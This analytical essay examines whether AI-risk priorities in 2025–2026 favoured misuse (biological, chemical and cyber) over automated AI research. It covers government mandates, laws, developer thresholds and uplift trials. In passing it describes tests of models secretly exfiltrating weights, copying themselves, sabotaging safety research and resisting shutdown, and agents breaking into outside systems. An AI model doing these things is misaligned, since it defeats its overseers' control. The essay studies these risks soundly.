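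The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, listed six areas of risk. Three were mainly about misuse: cyber misuse, criminal misuse and "dual-use science" (dangerous uses of scientific ability). The others were autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. The autonomous systems team had built a test of whether a model could secretly copy out another model's weights while doing a legitimate task, and planned to study whether models could sabotage research meant to make later models safer.

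The agenda describes the autonomy work at length but gives no details of the work on dual-use science, which the institute considered too sensitive to publish in full. The number of pages on each subject is therefore a poor guide to its priority. Some of the misuse work was at an early stage. The institute's tests of criminal misuse checked only whether a model would answer a single written request, such as how to embezzle money without alerting auditors. The institute planned trials with human participants to measure uplift, which these tests did not measure.

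Automated AI research wasn't one of the six areas, but the institute did study it. In 2024, before its change of name, it paid Epoch AI to interview researchers about the subject. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published in December, included simplified AI research tasks in its tests of autonomy, and tests of whether models could copy themselves to other computers. Success on the self-copying tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The report also covered the growing danger of misuse, and found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping to fix problems in laboratory experiments.

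### "Demonstrable risks" in the United States

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

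The statement does not mention misalignment, loss of control or automated AI research. The center's other tasks included comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries, looking for backdoors in foreign systems, and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

The word "demonstrable" favours risks that officials can show with existing tests. They can demonstrate a hacking ability by letting a model break into a practice network, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a future model would evade its developer's control. The list only gives examples, so CAISI could still study misalignment, and might find it when searching a foreign model for covert behaviour. But the published priorities had narrowed. When the British and American institutes jointly tested a Claude model in November 2024, they examined its abilities in biology,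 cyber, and software and AI development. Lutnick's list kept biology and cyber but left out AI development.

The mandate kept misuse but no longer explicitly included the risks associated with automated AI research, which is close to the opposite of crowding misuse out. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article about the new name, saw a turn away from reducing long-term risks and towards innovation, speed and global competition.

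Later documents support him, and suggest that misuse was not the center's main purpose either. In March 2026 NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, listed the center's five areas of focus:

- spreading AI through the US economy
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting secure deployment
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Work on biological weapons could fit under secure deployment, but the list doesn't mention it. Such work is more visible at a related body, NIST's consortium of companies and universities, which also dropped "safety" from its name. FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* that one of the consortium's six new task groups would work on chemical and biological security. None of the groups was specifically about misalignment.

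Concern about models acting on their own returned to American policy in 2026, after AI agents broke into outside organizations' systems during tests. The center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, issued guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation. In September the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

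A mandate also doesn't prove that an agency is carrying it out. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing safety reports on particular AI systems, according to an Associated Press story carried by América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The center may have kept testing in private, but outsiders could no longer see how it divided its effort.

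### Three lists of serious risks

Legal texts are harder to change than an agency's priorities. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, offers them a way to comply. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to those providers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a provider must always assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, and keep reducing each risk until it is acceptable.

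California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

The *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific review written for governments and has no legal force. Its second main edition appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was the chair. The report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market.

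| | CBRN weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Specified risk | Specified risk | Specified risk | Possible cause of loss of control |
| SB 53 | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Attack by a model without meaningful human oversight | Model evades its developer's or user's control | Not named |
| International report | Biological and chemical weapons, under malicious use | Under malicious use | Under malfunctions | No separate entry |

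All three documents include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malicious software and then runs the attack personally, the attack falls outside that part of the definition, however much damage it does.

Even the GTG-1002 spying campaign might not qualify under SB 53's cyber clause, because people approved the important steps and nothing in the public account suggests damage on the scale the law requires. That clause is therefore closer to the worry about autonomous AI systems than to the hacking in most threat reports. The weapons clause directly addresses misuse, although the law excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, an exclusion that resembles the idea of uplift.

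The documents' definitions of loss of control differ more than the table suggests. The EU code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. SB 53 covers a model that evades its developer or user, if the consequences are severe enough. The international report focuses mainly on systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. An AI agent that escaped for an afternoon and caused a billion dollars of damage could meet SB 53's definition without coming close to the scenario in the international report. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* says that policymakers have to act on loss of control without a shared understanding of the term.

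### Automated AI research as a cause of other harms

None of the three documents lists automated AI research as a risk in its own right. The EU code comes closest, naming the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models as one way people could lose control. It separately lists the ability to automate AI research among the model capabilities that providers should consider when they look for systemic risks.

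SB 53 addresses automated AI research indirectly. It requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. This may be the law's most relevant provision, because automated AI research would mostly happen inside these companies, often with models that the public can't yet use. But the provision applies to any internal use, and a company could comply without discussing how much of its research is done by AI. The international report covers AI's effect on AI research mainly in its discussion of how quickly capabilities might improve.

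Automated AI research could be missing from these documents even if their drafters thought it important, because the documents list harms, and faster AI progress is not a harm in the way that an epidemic or a power cut is. Someone who saw automated AI research mainly as an amplifier of other risks, as most of Field and colleagues' interviewees did, could reasonably list only those other risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

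The official lists of 2025 and early 2026 are better evidence about misuse. They all name CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, while automated AI research has at most a supporting role. If interest in automated AI research had pushed misuse aside across the whole field, these lists would probably have reflected it.

### Security politics and overlapping authors

Governments have their own reasons to emphasize misuse. Their police forces, intelligence agencies and defence laboratories already deal with terrorists, spies and criminals, so an AI institute working on misuse has obvious partners. Governments have no comparable agencies for misalignment. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interpreted the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the UK was turning towards the use of AI in defence and national security. On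 that reading, the UK institute's new name reflects the government's plans for using AI as much as its assessment of the risks.

The politics were more explicit in the US. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", yet he kept the tests for biological, chemical and cyber dangers. The administration disliked the language of AI safety but could still support work against weapons and hackers, which may be why misuse stayed on the American agenda, whatever AI safety researchers thought about it.

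This limits what official priorities can show about crowding out. If half of the independent researchers working on misuse had moved to automated AI research in 2025, security officials would still have cared about biological weapons, and the mandates could have read exactly the same. The documents are evidence against crowding out across the whole field, which includes governments, but they provide very little evidence about what academics and non-profit groups chose to study. They also can't show whether misuse received a smaller share of attention, because a list of risks doesn't show how much work each one gets.

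The documents are also not fully independent of the companies. SB 53 lets large developers define their own capability thresholds. The international report cites the companies' precautionary safeguards of 2025 in its discussion of biological weapons. Citing a precaution by Anthropic or OpenAI in an official document confirms that experts took it seriously, but does not provide independent evidence of the danger.

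The same people also helped write several of these documents. Bengio chaired the international report and one of the working groups that drafted the EU code, and the AI Security Institute lists him on its advisory board. The agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached it. But Bengio also helped write the Chan paper, so at least one of the most prominent people worried about automated AI research was helping to keep biological weapons and cyberattacks on official lists over the same period.

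## How did the same companies treat automated AI research?

Anthropic and OpenAI also tested the models covered by their biological safeguards for skill at AI research, and published the results in the same system cards. Neither company concluded that its model had reached a threshold for automated AI research. Their thresholds for the two risks measure different things and require different safeguards, so these results don't show that the companies ranked biology higher.

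### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic gave two reasons for tracking models' ability to automate AI research. A model that could do a large share of AI research on its own might speed up progress until the company could no longer assess and reduce risks in time. Skill at AI research might also be an early sign of skill at other research, and of models that can work with little supervision. Anthropic would then worry about misaligned models and about people with access to far more computing power than others.

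The lowest of the three levels for automated AI research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is a checkpoint. A model reaches it by completing, on its own, a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert 2–8 hours. Showing that a model falls short of the checkpoint is enough to rule out the higher levels too. Anthropic aims to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reaches the checkpoint, and then starts testing for the next level.

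A model reaches that next level, AI R&D-4, when it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic must then apply ASL-3 security and write an "affirmative case" that identifies the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level.

The highest level, AI R&D-5, is the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically. Anthropic measures this progress in "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. It estimates that from 2018 to 2024, the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms added the equivalent of another 2.8-fold a year and improvements made after the main training run about 3-fold. Multiplying these gives about 35-fold a year. A model reaches AI R&D-5 if it compresses two years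 of such progress into one, a roughly thousandfold increase in effective compute (35 × 35).

The 3-fold figure is an informal estimate. If Anthropic had estimated 2-fold instead, the threshold would be about 550-fold, so the definition is less exact than it looks.

At AI R&D-5, the policy requires at least protection against states stealing the model weights. Anthropic expected to need much stronger safeguards at this level, but admitted that it had "not yet fleshed these out to the point of detailed commitments". Its plans for the next biological level, which concerns help for state weapons programmes, also lacked detail. Anthropic expected that level to require ASL-4 safeguards and promised to describe them in a later update. The lack of detail at AI R&D-5 therefore isn't good evidence that Anthropic neglected AI research in favour of biology.

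Anthropic had also revised these levels more than once. Its 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and keep running on their own. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had originally envisioned, did not need ASL-3. It replaced that threshold with the checkpoint and added a threshold for AI research, which covered both replacing an entry-level researcher and dramatically speeding up progress. Anthropic expected models that reached the new threshold to need protection against theft by states. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, and the lower half, AI R&D-4, required only ASL-3 security, which was weaker than Anthropic had earlier expected to need. The same revision added the higher biological level, so Anthropic was working out both concerns in more detail at the same time.

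### How Claude Opus 4 scored

Anthropic used two tests for the checkpoint, and they gave different results. The first had 42 real software problems, each of which would take an engineer more than an hour. To pass, a model had to solve more than half of them, averaged over ten runs. Opus 4 solved 16.6. In the second test, the model had to write an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. If a model succeeded in more than 20% of attempts, Anthropic could not rule out that it had reached the checkpoint. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts, or about 33%. Sonnet 4 also passed, and Anthropic declared the test saturated.

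Much of the case therefore rested on harder tests designed for AI R&D-4, six of which were engineering tasks. In the most striking result, Opus 4's best attempt at rewriting a piece of low-level code made it run 72.65 times as fast, compared with about 16 times for Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 passed easier versions of the task but not the hardest.

A result like that does not mean AI research would go 72 times as fast. If the code took up half the time of a training run, speeding it up 72-fold would not quite halve the total. When Anthropic asked Opus 4 to speed up the training of a small language model, a task closer to the company's own work, the average speedup was just under 3-fold. An expert's solution achieved a 4-fold speedup.

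The other engineering results were mixed. Opus 4 once beat the required score for training a simulated four-legged robot, but most of its attempts fell well short. It also had to build a compiler, which translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. The compiler passed 64% of the basic tests and 9% of the advanced ones, below the 90% Anthropic required.

A separate suite contained small research tasks, some of them scaled-down versions of projects Anthropic's researchers had worked on. The company was confident that a score below 0.6 ruled out AI R&D-4. Opus 4 scored 0.355, lower than Sonnet 3.7's 0.440. Anthropic suspected this was partly because it had tuned the prompts for Sonnet 3.7. The test may therefore have understated what Opus 4 could do, but its score would have had to rise by nearly 70% to reach 0.6.

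Four members of Anthropic's technical staff spent over two hours trying to use Opus 4 for their own research. None of them thought it could completely replace a junior researcher, though it made them somewhat more productive. Four people are too few to measure a productivity gain, but their unanimous answer is consistent with the low score on the research suite.

The evidence that Opus 4 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold was stronger than the evidence that it was below the biological one. The biological planning trial came close to the limit, and outside experts were worried. For both risks, the policy requires Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic could therefore apply the rule evenly and still activate safeguards only for biology.

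The rule later became harder to apply to AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the AI R&D-4 threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the threshold. But when it launched Opus 4.5, it had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by any clearly more capable model. This resembles its precaution in biology, since Anthropic was doing some of what the threshold would require without finding that a model had crossed it.

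### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI calls the same concern "AI self-improvement". A model is High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable assistant with the skills of a mid-career research engineer, compared with what they had in 2024. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognize this from either an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists or several months in which advances like the one from its o1 model to o3 take about four weeks each, a fifth of the time they took in 2024.

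The companies set different thresholds. Anthropic's highest level, AI R&D-5, is defined by a doubling of the pace of progress, while OpenAI's Critical level uses a fivefold pace. If AI tripled the pace, Anthropic would have reached AI R&D-5, but OpenAI's measure of pace would still be below Critical. The comparison is rough because the companies measure progress differently and use different baseline years. Still, a company's choice of definition could delay or bring forward its obligations by years, even if its concern about the risk stayed the same.

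OpenAI also requires fewer safeguards for High in self-improvement than for High in biology. Both require the same standard of security, but only biology requires safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI treats High in self-improvement mainly as a deadline for making significant progress on the larger investments in safety and security that Critical would require. For Critical, OpenAI makes the same promise to halt development as it does in biology.

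OpenAI explicitly tied its requirement for protection against a misaligned model to High in hacking, rather than High in self-improvement, for models it uses on a large scale internally. Elsewhere in the framework, it lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response if a model can also carry out long harmful plans without human direction.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework made automated AI research more prominent and two kinds of misuse less so, which could look like crowding out. OpenAI gave self-improvement its own category, having previously included it in a broader one called model autonomy. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of risks that need more research, and removed persuasion from the framework.

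However, OpenAI gave reasons unrelated to making room for self-improvement. It wrote that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It also moved two other parts of the old autonomy category, including models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, to the research list, and kept biological weapons and hacking among its three main categories.

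### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent was no better than earlier models at the software and research tasks it uses to track self-improvement. It had four tests:

- 97 multiple-choice questions based on its interviews for research engineers
- 477 real software problems from public projects
- code changes that OpenAI employees had made, which the model had to reproduce well enough to pass hidden tests
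- published AI research papers, whose results the model had to replicate from scratch

Every model since o1 had scored about the same on the interview questions. For the last test, researchers had split the work of replicating 20 papers into 8,316 separately graded steps. OpenAI tested the agent on ten of the papers, and its scores were similar to o3's.

These results help explain why the same product approached one threshold and not the other. The agent's main advance was in finding and combining information online, which produced its best result in biology. Browsing didn't help it answer the interview questions or replicate the papers, even though their code was available online. A product whose main advance was in programming might well have alarmed OpenAI about self-improvement first.

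Most of the evidence OpenAI published for its self-improvement finding was that the model was no better than o3, which puts it below High only if o3 was below High. In biology, OpenAI did not rely on a comparison with the previous model, because it had allowed for the possibility that small improvements would add up. High is supposed to mean a certain increase in what OpenAI's researchers achieve with the model, but none of the four tests measured that directly. Anthropic's survey was tiny, but it asked researchers about their own work.

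### Why biology could come first without ranking first

The timing of a company's safeguards depends on how quickly models improve at the relevant ability, where the company has set the threshold, and how it measures the ability. A company could therefore consider automated AI research far more dangerous than biological misuse and still activate its biological safeguards years earlier.

Anthropic's biological threshold applies to a model that significantly helps a person, while its AI R&D-4 threshold applies to one that fully replaces a person. If Anthropic had swapped these standards, it might have struggled to rule out significant help with AI research in May 2025, because Opus 4 already made its researchers somewhat more productive. But it could easily have ruled out Opus 4 doing all of a novice weapon-maker's work, including the laboratory work.

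A company might set a low threshold because it is especially worried about a risk, but biological harm also starts at an earlier stage than harm from automated AI research. A model that helps a single novice could contribute to a pandemic, while one that helps an AI researcher mostly produces ordinary software sooner and becomes dangerous later, if the help adds up to much faster progress or to work that people can't check. A company that considered the two risks equally serious would still have good reason to set the biological threshold at an earlier stage.

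The safeguards also differ in how visible they are to the public. If Opus 4 had reached AI R&D-4 as well, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case about misalignment, and the security it was already introducing would have met the other requirement. Customers would have seen no new classifier or extra refusals. AI R&D-4 would not have required any further protection against misuse, although people could also misuse a model that does research. Counting the safeguards that customers can see therefore makes biology look like the higher priority, even if the company ranks the two risks equally.

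The number of tests is a slightly better guide to effort, because Anthropic ran them whether or not a model reached a threshold. Going by its headings, the Claude 4 system card reports ten evaluations in biology and ten in autonomy, counting the six engineering tasks separately, so neither subject looks neglected. But the count is still a poor measure of the work involved. A two-day trial with several groups of participants and outside graders takes far more work than asking four colleagues to try a model for an afternoon, and building a realistic research task may take an engineer weeks.

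### One security standard for two risks

The biological threshold and AI R&D-4 both require ASL-3 security because stolen weights are dangerous. A thief could run a model with dangerous biological knowledge without the classifiers. Clymer and colleagues point out that a thief could also use a model that can do AI research to build more powerful systems without recruiting talented researchers. The same physical keys, approvals and limits on outgoing data protect both kinds of model from theft.

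Economists call the cost of such work a joint cost, because the work serves two purposes and there is no single correct way to divide the cost between them. If Anthropic had 50 people protecting its model weights, an outsider could count all 50 toward misuse, all 50 toward automated AI research, or any split in between. A clean comparison is possible only for work that serves a single concern, such as the biological classifiers or the affirmative case about misalignment. In May 2025 Anthropic needed the classifiers but did not yet need the affirmative case, so even that comparison would partly reflect which threshold came first.

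The two concerns also didn't have to compete in this part of the work. Anthropic activated the security standard because of biological risk, before it had found any model to be at AI R&D-4, so a precaution against misuse also gave early protection against the risk from automated AI research. Anthropic needed the standard for its own research too, because once a model required ASL-3 security, the company could not train another model of equal or greater ability until that security was in place. Missing safeguards against misuse could delay a release but would not have stopped training.

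The shared standard probably suits biology better. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, because the company reasoned that a model at this level should not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That's plausible in biology, where a model that helps novices may add little for a state with its own weapons scientists. It's less convincing for AI R&D-4, because a state with enough computing power could run thousands of copies of an automated researcher.

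Clymer and colleagues also call for protection against very well-resourced attackers, but only by the time AI agents could, within about a year and with little human help, improve enough to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. That threshold is closer to AI R&D-5, for which Anthropic's policy does require protection against states. The security at AI R&D-4 is adequate only if Anthropic has enough time to strengthen it before reaching AI R&D-5. Anthropic would have little time if thousands of automated junior researchers could soon dramatically accelerate AI progress, and Clymer and colleagues warn that defending against the most capable attackers would take years of work.

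They also want security that stops an AI system from copying out its own weights. The attackers Anthropic lists for ASL-3 to withstand are all people or organizations. Some of the controls, such as the limits on outgoing data, would probably hinder a model too, but Anthropic did not have to show this. It mentioned AI systems that try to subvert their operators' goals only as an example of a future risk for which it expected to refine its framework.

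## Was misuse only easier to test and block?

A sceptic could acknowledge everything Anthropic and OpenAI did about biology in 2025 and still doubt that misuse kept its priority. Biology may have got the strictest safeguards because it was the easiest serious risk to turn into a defined threat, a test with a pass mark and a safeguard that staff could switch on. If so, the safeguards reflect what the companies knew how to do and are very weak evidence of what worried them most.

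Biology did suit that process. The attacker was familiar, someone with a little scientific training who wants to kill a lot of people. Developers could hire biodefence specialists to write questions and grade answers, and could compare a model's scores with those of human experts. Anthropic and other leading developers also share SecureBio's virology test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so they didn't have to build every test themselves. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that by July 2025 every safety framework from a leading developer mentioned biological risk. Very few people ask a chatbot about pathogens, so a classifier can block the dangerous material without most customers noticing.

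Automated AI research is harder to block than misuse. The person asking a model to speed up training code may be one of the developer's own engineers, in which case there is no malicious user to ban. A classifier that blocked AI research would also block one of the uses the developer most wants. Karnofsky's idea of a forcing function explains how effort could then shift towards biology without anyone deciding that biological risk matters most.

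That is a good argument, but it doesn't separate testing whether a model is dangerous from stopping people from using it dangerously. In biology, testing was hard and stopping misuse was comparatively easy.

### Why biological risk was hard to measure

By May 2025 the virology test was saturated, and written planning was only a weak proxy for making a weapon. Anthropic acknowledged it wasn't sure how uplift on any of its evaluations translated into real-world uplift.

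Planning trials had also given conflicting results. A RAND experiment with models from summer 2023 found no significant difference between teams with and without a model, whereas Opus 4 more than doubled scores in Anthropic's trial. Better models probably explain much of the gap, but the two studies also differed in design. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) criticizes such studies for using inconsistent definitions of a non-expert, comparisons for the model, and methods of scoring plans. Because of these inconsistencies, two developers could run honest trials on the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

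There was almost no laboratory evidence. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Those with Claude did no better, but everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested that practical skill might be less of a barrier than many experts had assumed. Both findings were weak evidence because the pilot had only eight participants and the procedures were easy.

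### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Much better evidence came after the decisions of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work. The research organization Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, helped fund it. Each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

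The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They all had four hours of training in how to use AI. Then 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks: using a pipette, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together these tasks modelled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, though the virus was a stand-in of the kind used in gene therapy.

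Participants got goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from its release in August. The safety classifiers were turned off, so the trial tested some of the models that had received the new safeguards, in roughly the condition an attacker would want.

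The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

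Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the main result is very imprecise. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The result therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference.

Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a novice with only the internet had a 20% chance of completing a task, the central estimate would put the chance with AI at 28%, but anything from about 15% to 52% would be consistent with the data. A small gain per task could in principle build up over a long project, but the estimate for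 the whole core sequence was no larger, at 1.32. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

The trial makes a very large effect unlikely. Mid-2025 models did not turn ordinary students into competent virologists in eight weeks. But they could still have doubled the success rate, which would matter a great deal if even one extra success could start a pandemic.

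The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But a real attacker could have more than eight weeks. The people who gain most from a model may also know more than these participants did. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training in biology could benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

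### What the trial can tell us about newer models

The same generation of models helped much more with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets where an expert score was available. The models often did better still when working alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

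An obvious explanation for the gap between those results and the laboratory trial is that a chatbot can't teach steady hands or a practised eye, which biologists call tacit knowledge. If that fully explained the gap, better models would not help novices much more than the models of 2025 did.

But some of the failures in the laboratory began with bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, reanalysed the AI group's conversations and notebooks from the trial. For the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a stock of 17 and then assemble them by hand. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people who requested the correct pieces. Only 12 of them finished the task, and this 21% success rate looked like a failure of laboratory skill. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several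 pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people started their last attempt with the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the manual step may have been as high as 41%.

Choosing the pieces is a problem a model can solve on a screen. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. The 41% is an upper estimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have worked more carefully. Still, the reanalysis makes it risky to treat the 2025 result as a permanent limit.

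Some scientists at SecureBio doubt that the limit was ever very strong. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. Automation may also replace some of those skills. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, one of OpenAI's 2025 models wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA successfully. The experiment shows that a robot can do such manual work, though few amateurs own one.

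The trial is therefore a useful record of mid-2025 but a poor guide to the end of 2026. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Repeating it for every model would be impractical, because the results appeared six months after the last session and the companies had released stronger models by then. In a reflection published by METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors notes that in-depth studies often don't fit commercial release cycles.

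Developers were still using the quicker method late in 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, some with the company's new model, Beam, and others with an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledges that the trial had no laboratory component, that its results were not statistically significant, and that the company's own laboratory trials were at an early stage. Because the baseline is another model, a trial like this can show that releasing Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers, but not that either model is safe.

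The claim that biology was easy to test is mostly wrong. AI research was easier to test in some respects, because Anthropic could grade most of those tests by running the model's code, needed no laboratory, and already employed the relevant experts.

### Why biological misuse was easier to block

A developer that can't tell whether its model is dangerous can still stop the model from discussing a dangerous subject. This works best when harmful requests look different from ordinary ones. Many hacking requests don't, because a thief and a security tester want the same code. Similarly, a propagandist and a campaign speechwriter both want a persuasive speech. Biology has this problem too, since vaccine researchers study dangerous viruses, but it affects few people. Anthropic and OpenAI could use some extra computing and frustrate some biologists without making their products much worse for anyone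 else.

Even so, blocking was not easy at first. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. Developers deliberately allow much of that information, so the figure doesn't measure access to weapons instructions, but it suggests that the ordinary safeguards of the time did little to hinder novices. To build stronger ones, Anthropic needed a research programme, thousands of hours of attacks by paid outsiders, and help from teams that had other work.

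This complicates the sceptic's argument. Misuse was easier to block in May 2025 partly because Anthropic had cared about it earlier and worked on it. If the company had spent the same effort on another risk, that one might have looked like the convenient choice by 2025.

### Comparing five kinds of misuse

Some kinds of misuse are easier to test or block than others, and some are more severe. If ease determined which kinds got binding safeguards, the easiest should have got them first, regardless of severity. Anthropic and OpenAI had the following arrangements in spring 2025.

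| | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Threshold, many in-house and outside tests, classifiers | Threshold, with priority in testing |
| Chemical weapons | Same threshold, no in-house tests, no classifier at launch | Same threshold, judged mainly from biological tests |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Same threshold, tests by a US agency | Research list, no threshold |
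| Hacking | Many tests, no formal threshold | Threshold |
| Persuasion | Not one of the policy's areas for testing | Removed from the framework |

Biology and chemistry make the cleanest comparison because they share a threshold at both Anthropic and OpenAI. In this comparison, the severity of the threat predicts which one got priority, while ease of testing and blocking does not. Chemistry was not obviously harder to block, since Anthropic had already built classifiers for it and invited the public to attack them. Yet the classifiers for Opus 4 covered only biology, and Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own "in favor of prioritizing biological risks". For chemistry it relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes and on some other safeguards. OpenAI promised safeguards against both kinds of weapon but put biological tests first, citing the higher potential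 severity of biological threats.

Anthropic's sentence about chemistry is also one of the few plain statements by a developer that one kind of safety work displaced another. Biological testing displaced chemical testing, and automated AI research was not involved.

For nuclear weapons, by contrast, the difficulty of measurement did keep one of the gravest risks out of the usual process. OpenAI moved them to its research list because nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting. Anthropic left the testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, its partner since February 2024, which gives the company only high-level results. Difficulty of measurement may not have been the only reason, though. OpenAI also pointed out that a bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialized equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. A severe harm is a weaker reason for safeguards if the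 model adds little to the danger.

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, show that a company can at least run planning trials in all four fields. They compared people who planned an attack with a model, people who planned without one, and people who first planned alone and then revised the plan with a model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, which is awkward for Anthropic and OpenAI because neither had given that field much separate attention. But the study set the bar at 100 casualties, far fewer than a pandemic would cause, and its nuclear scenario covered obtaining and smuggling material but not building a weapon, so the field with measurable uplift is not necessarily the most dangerous one.

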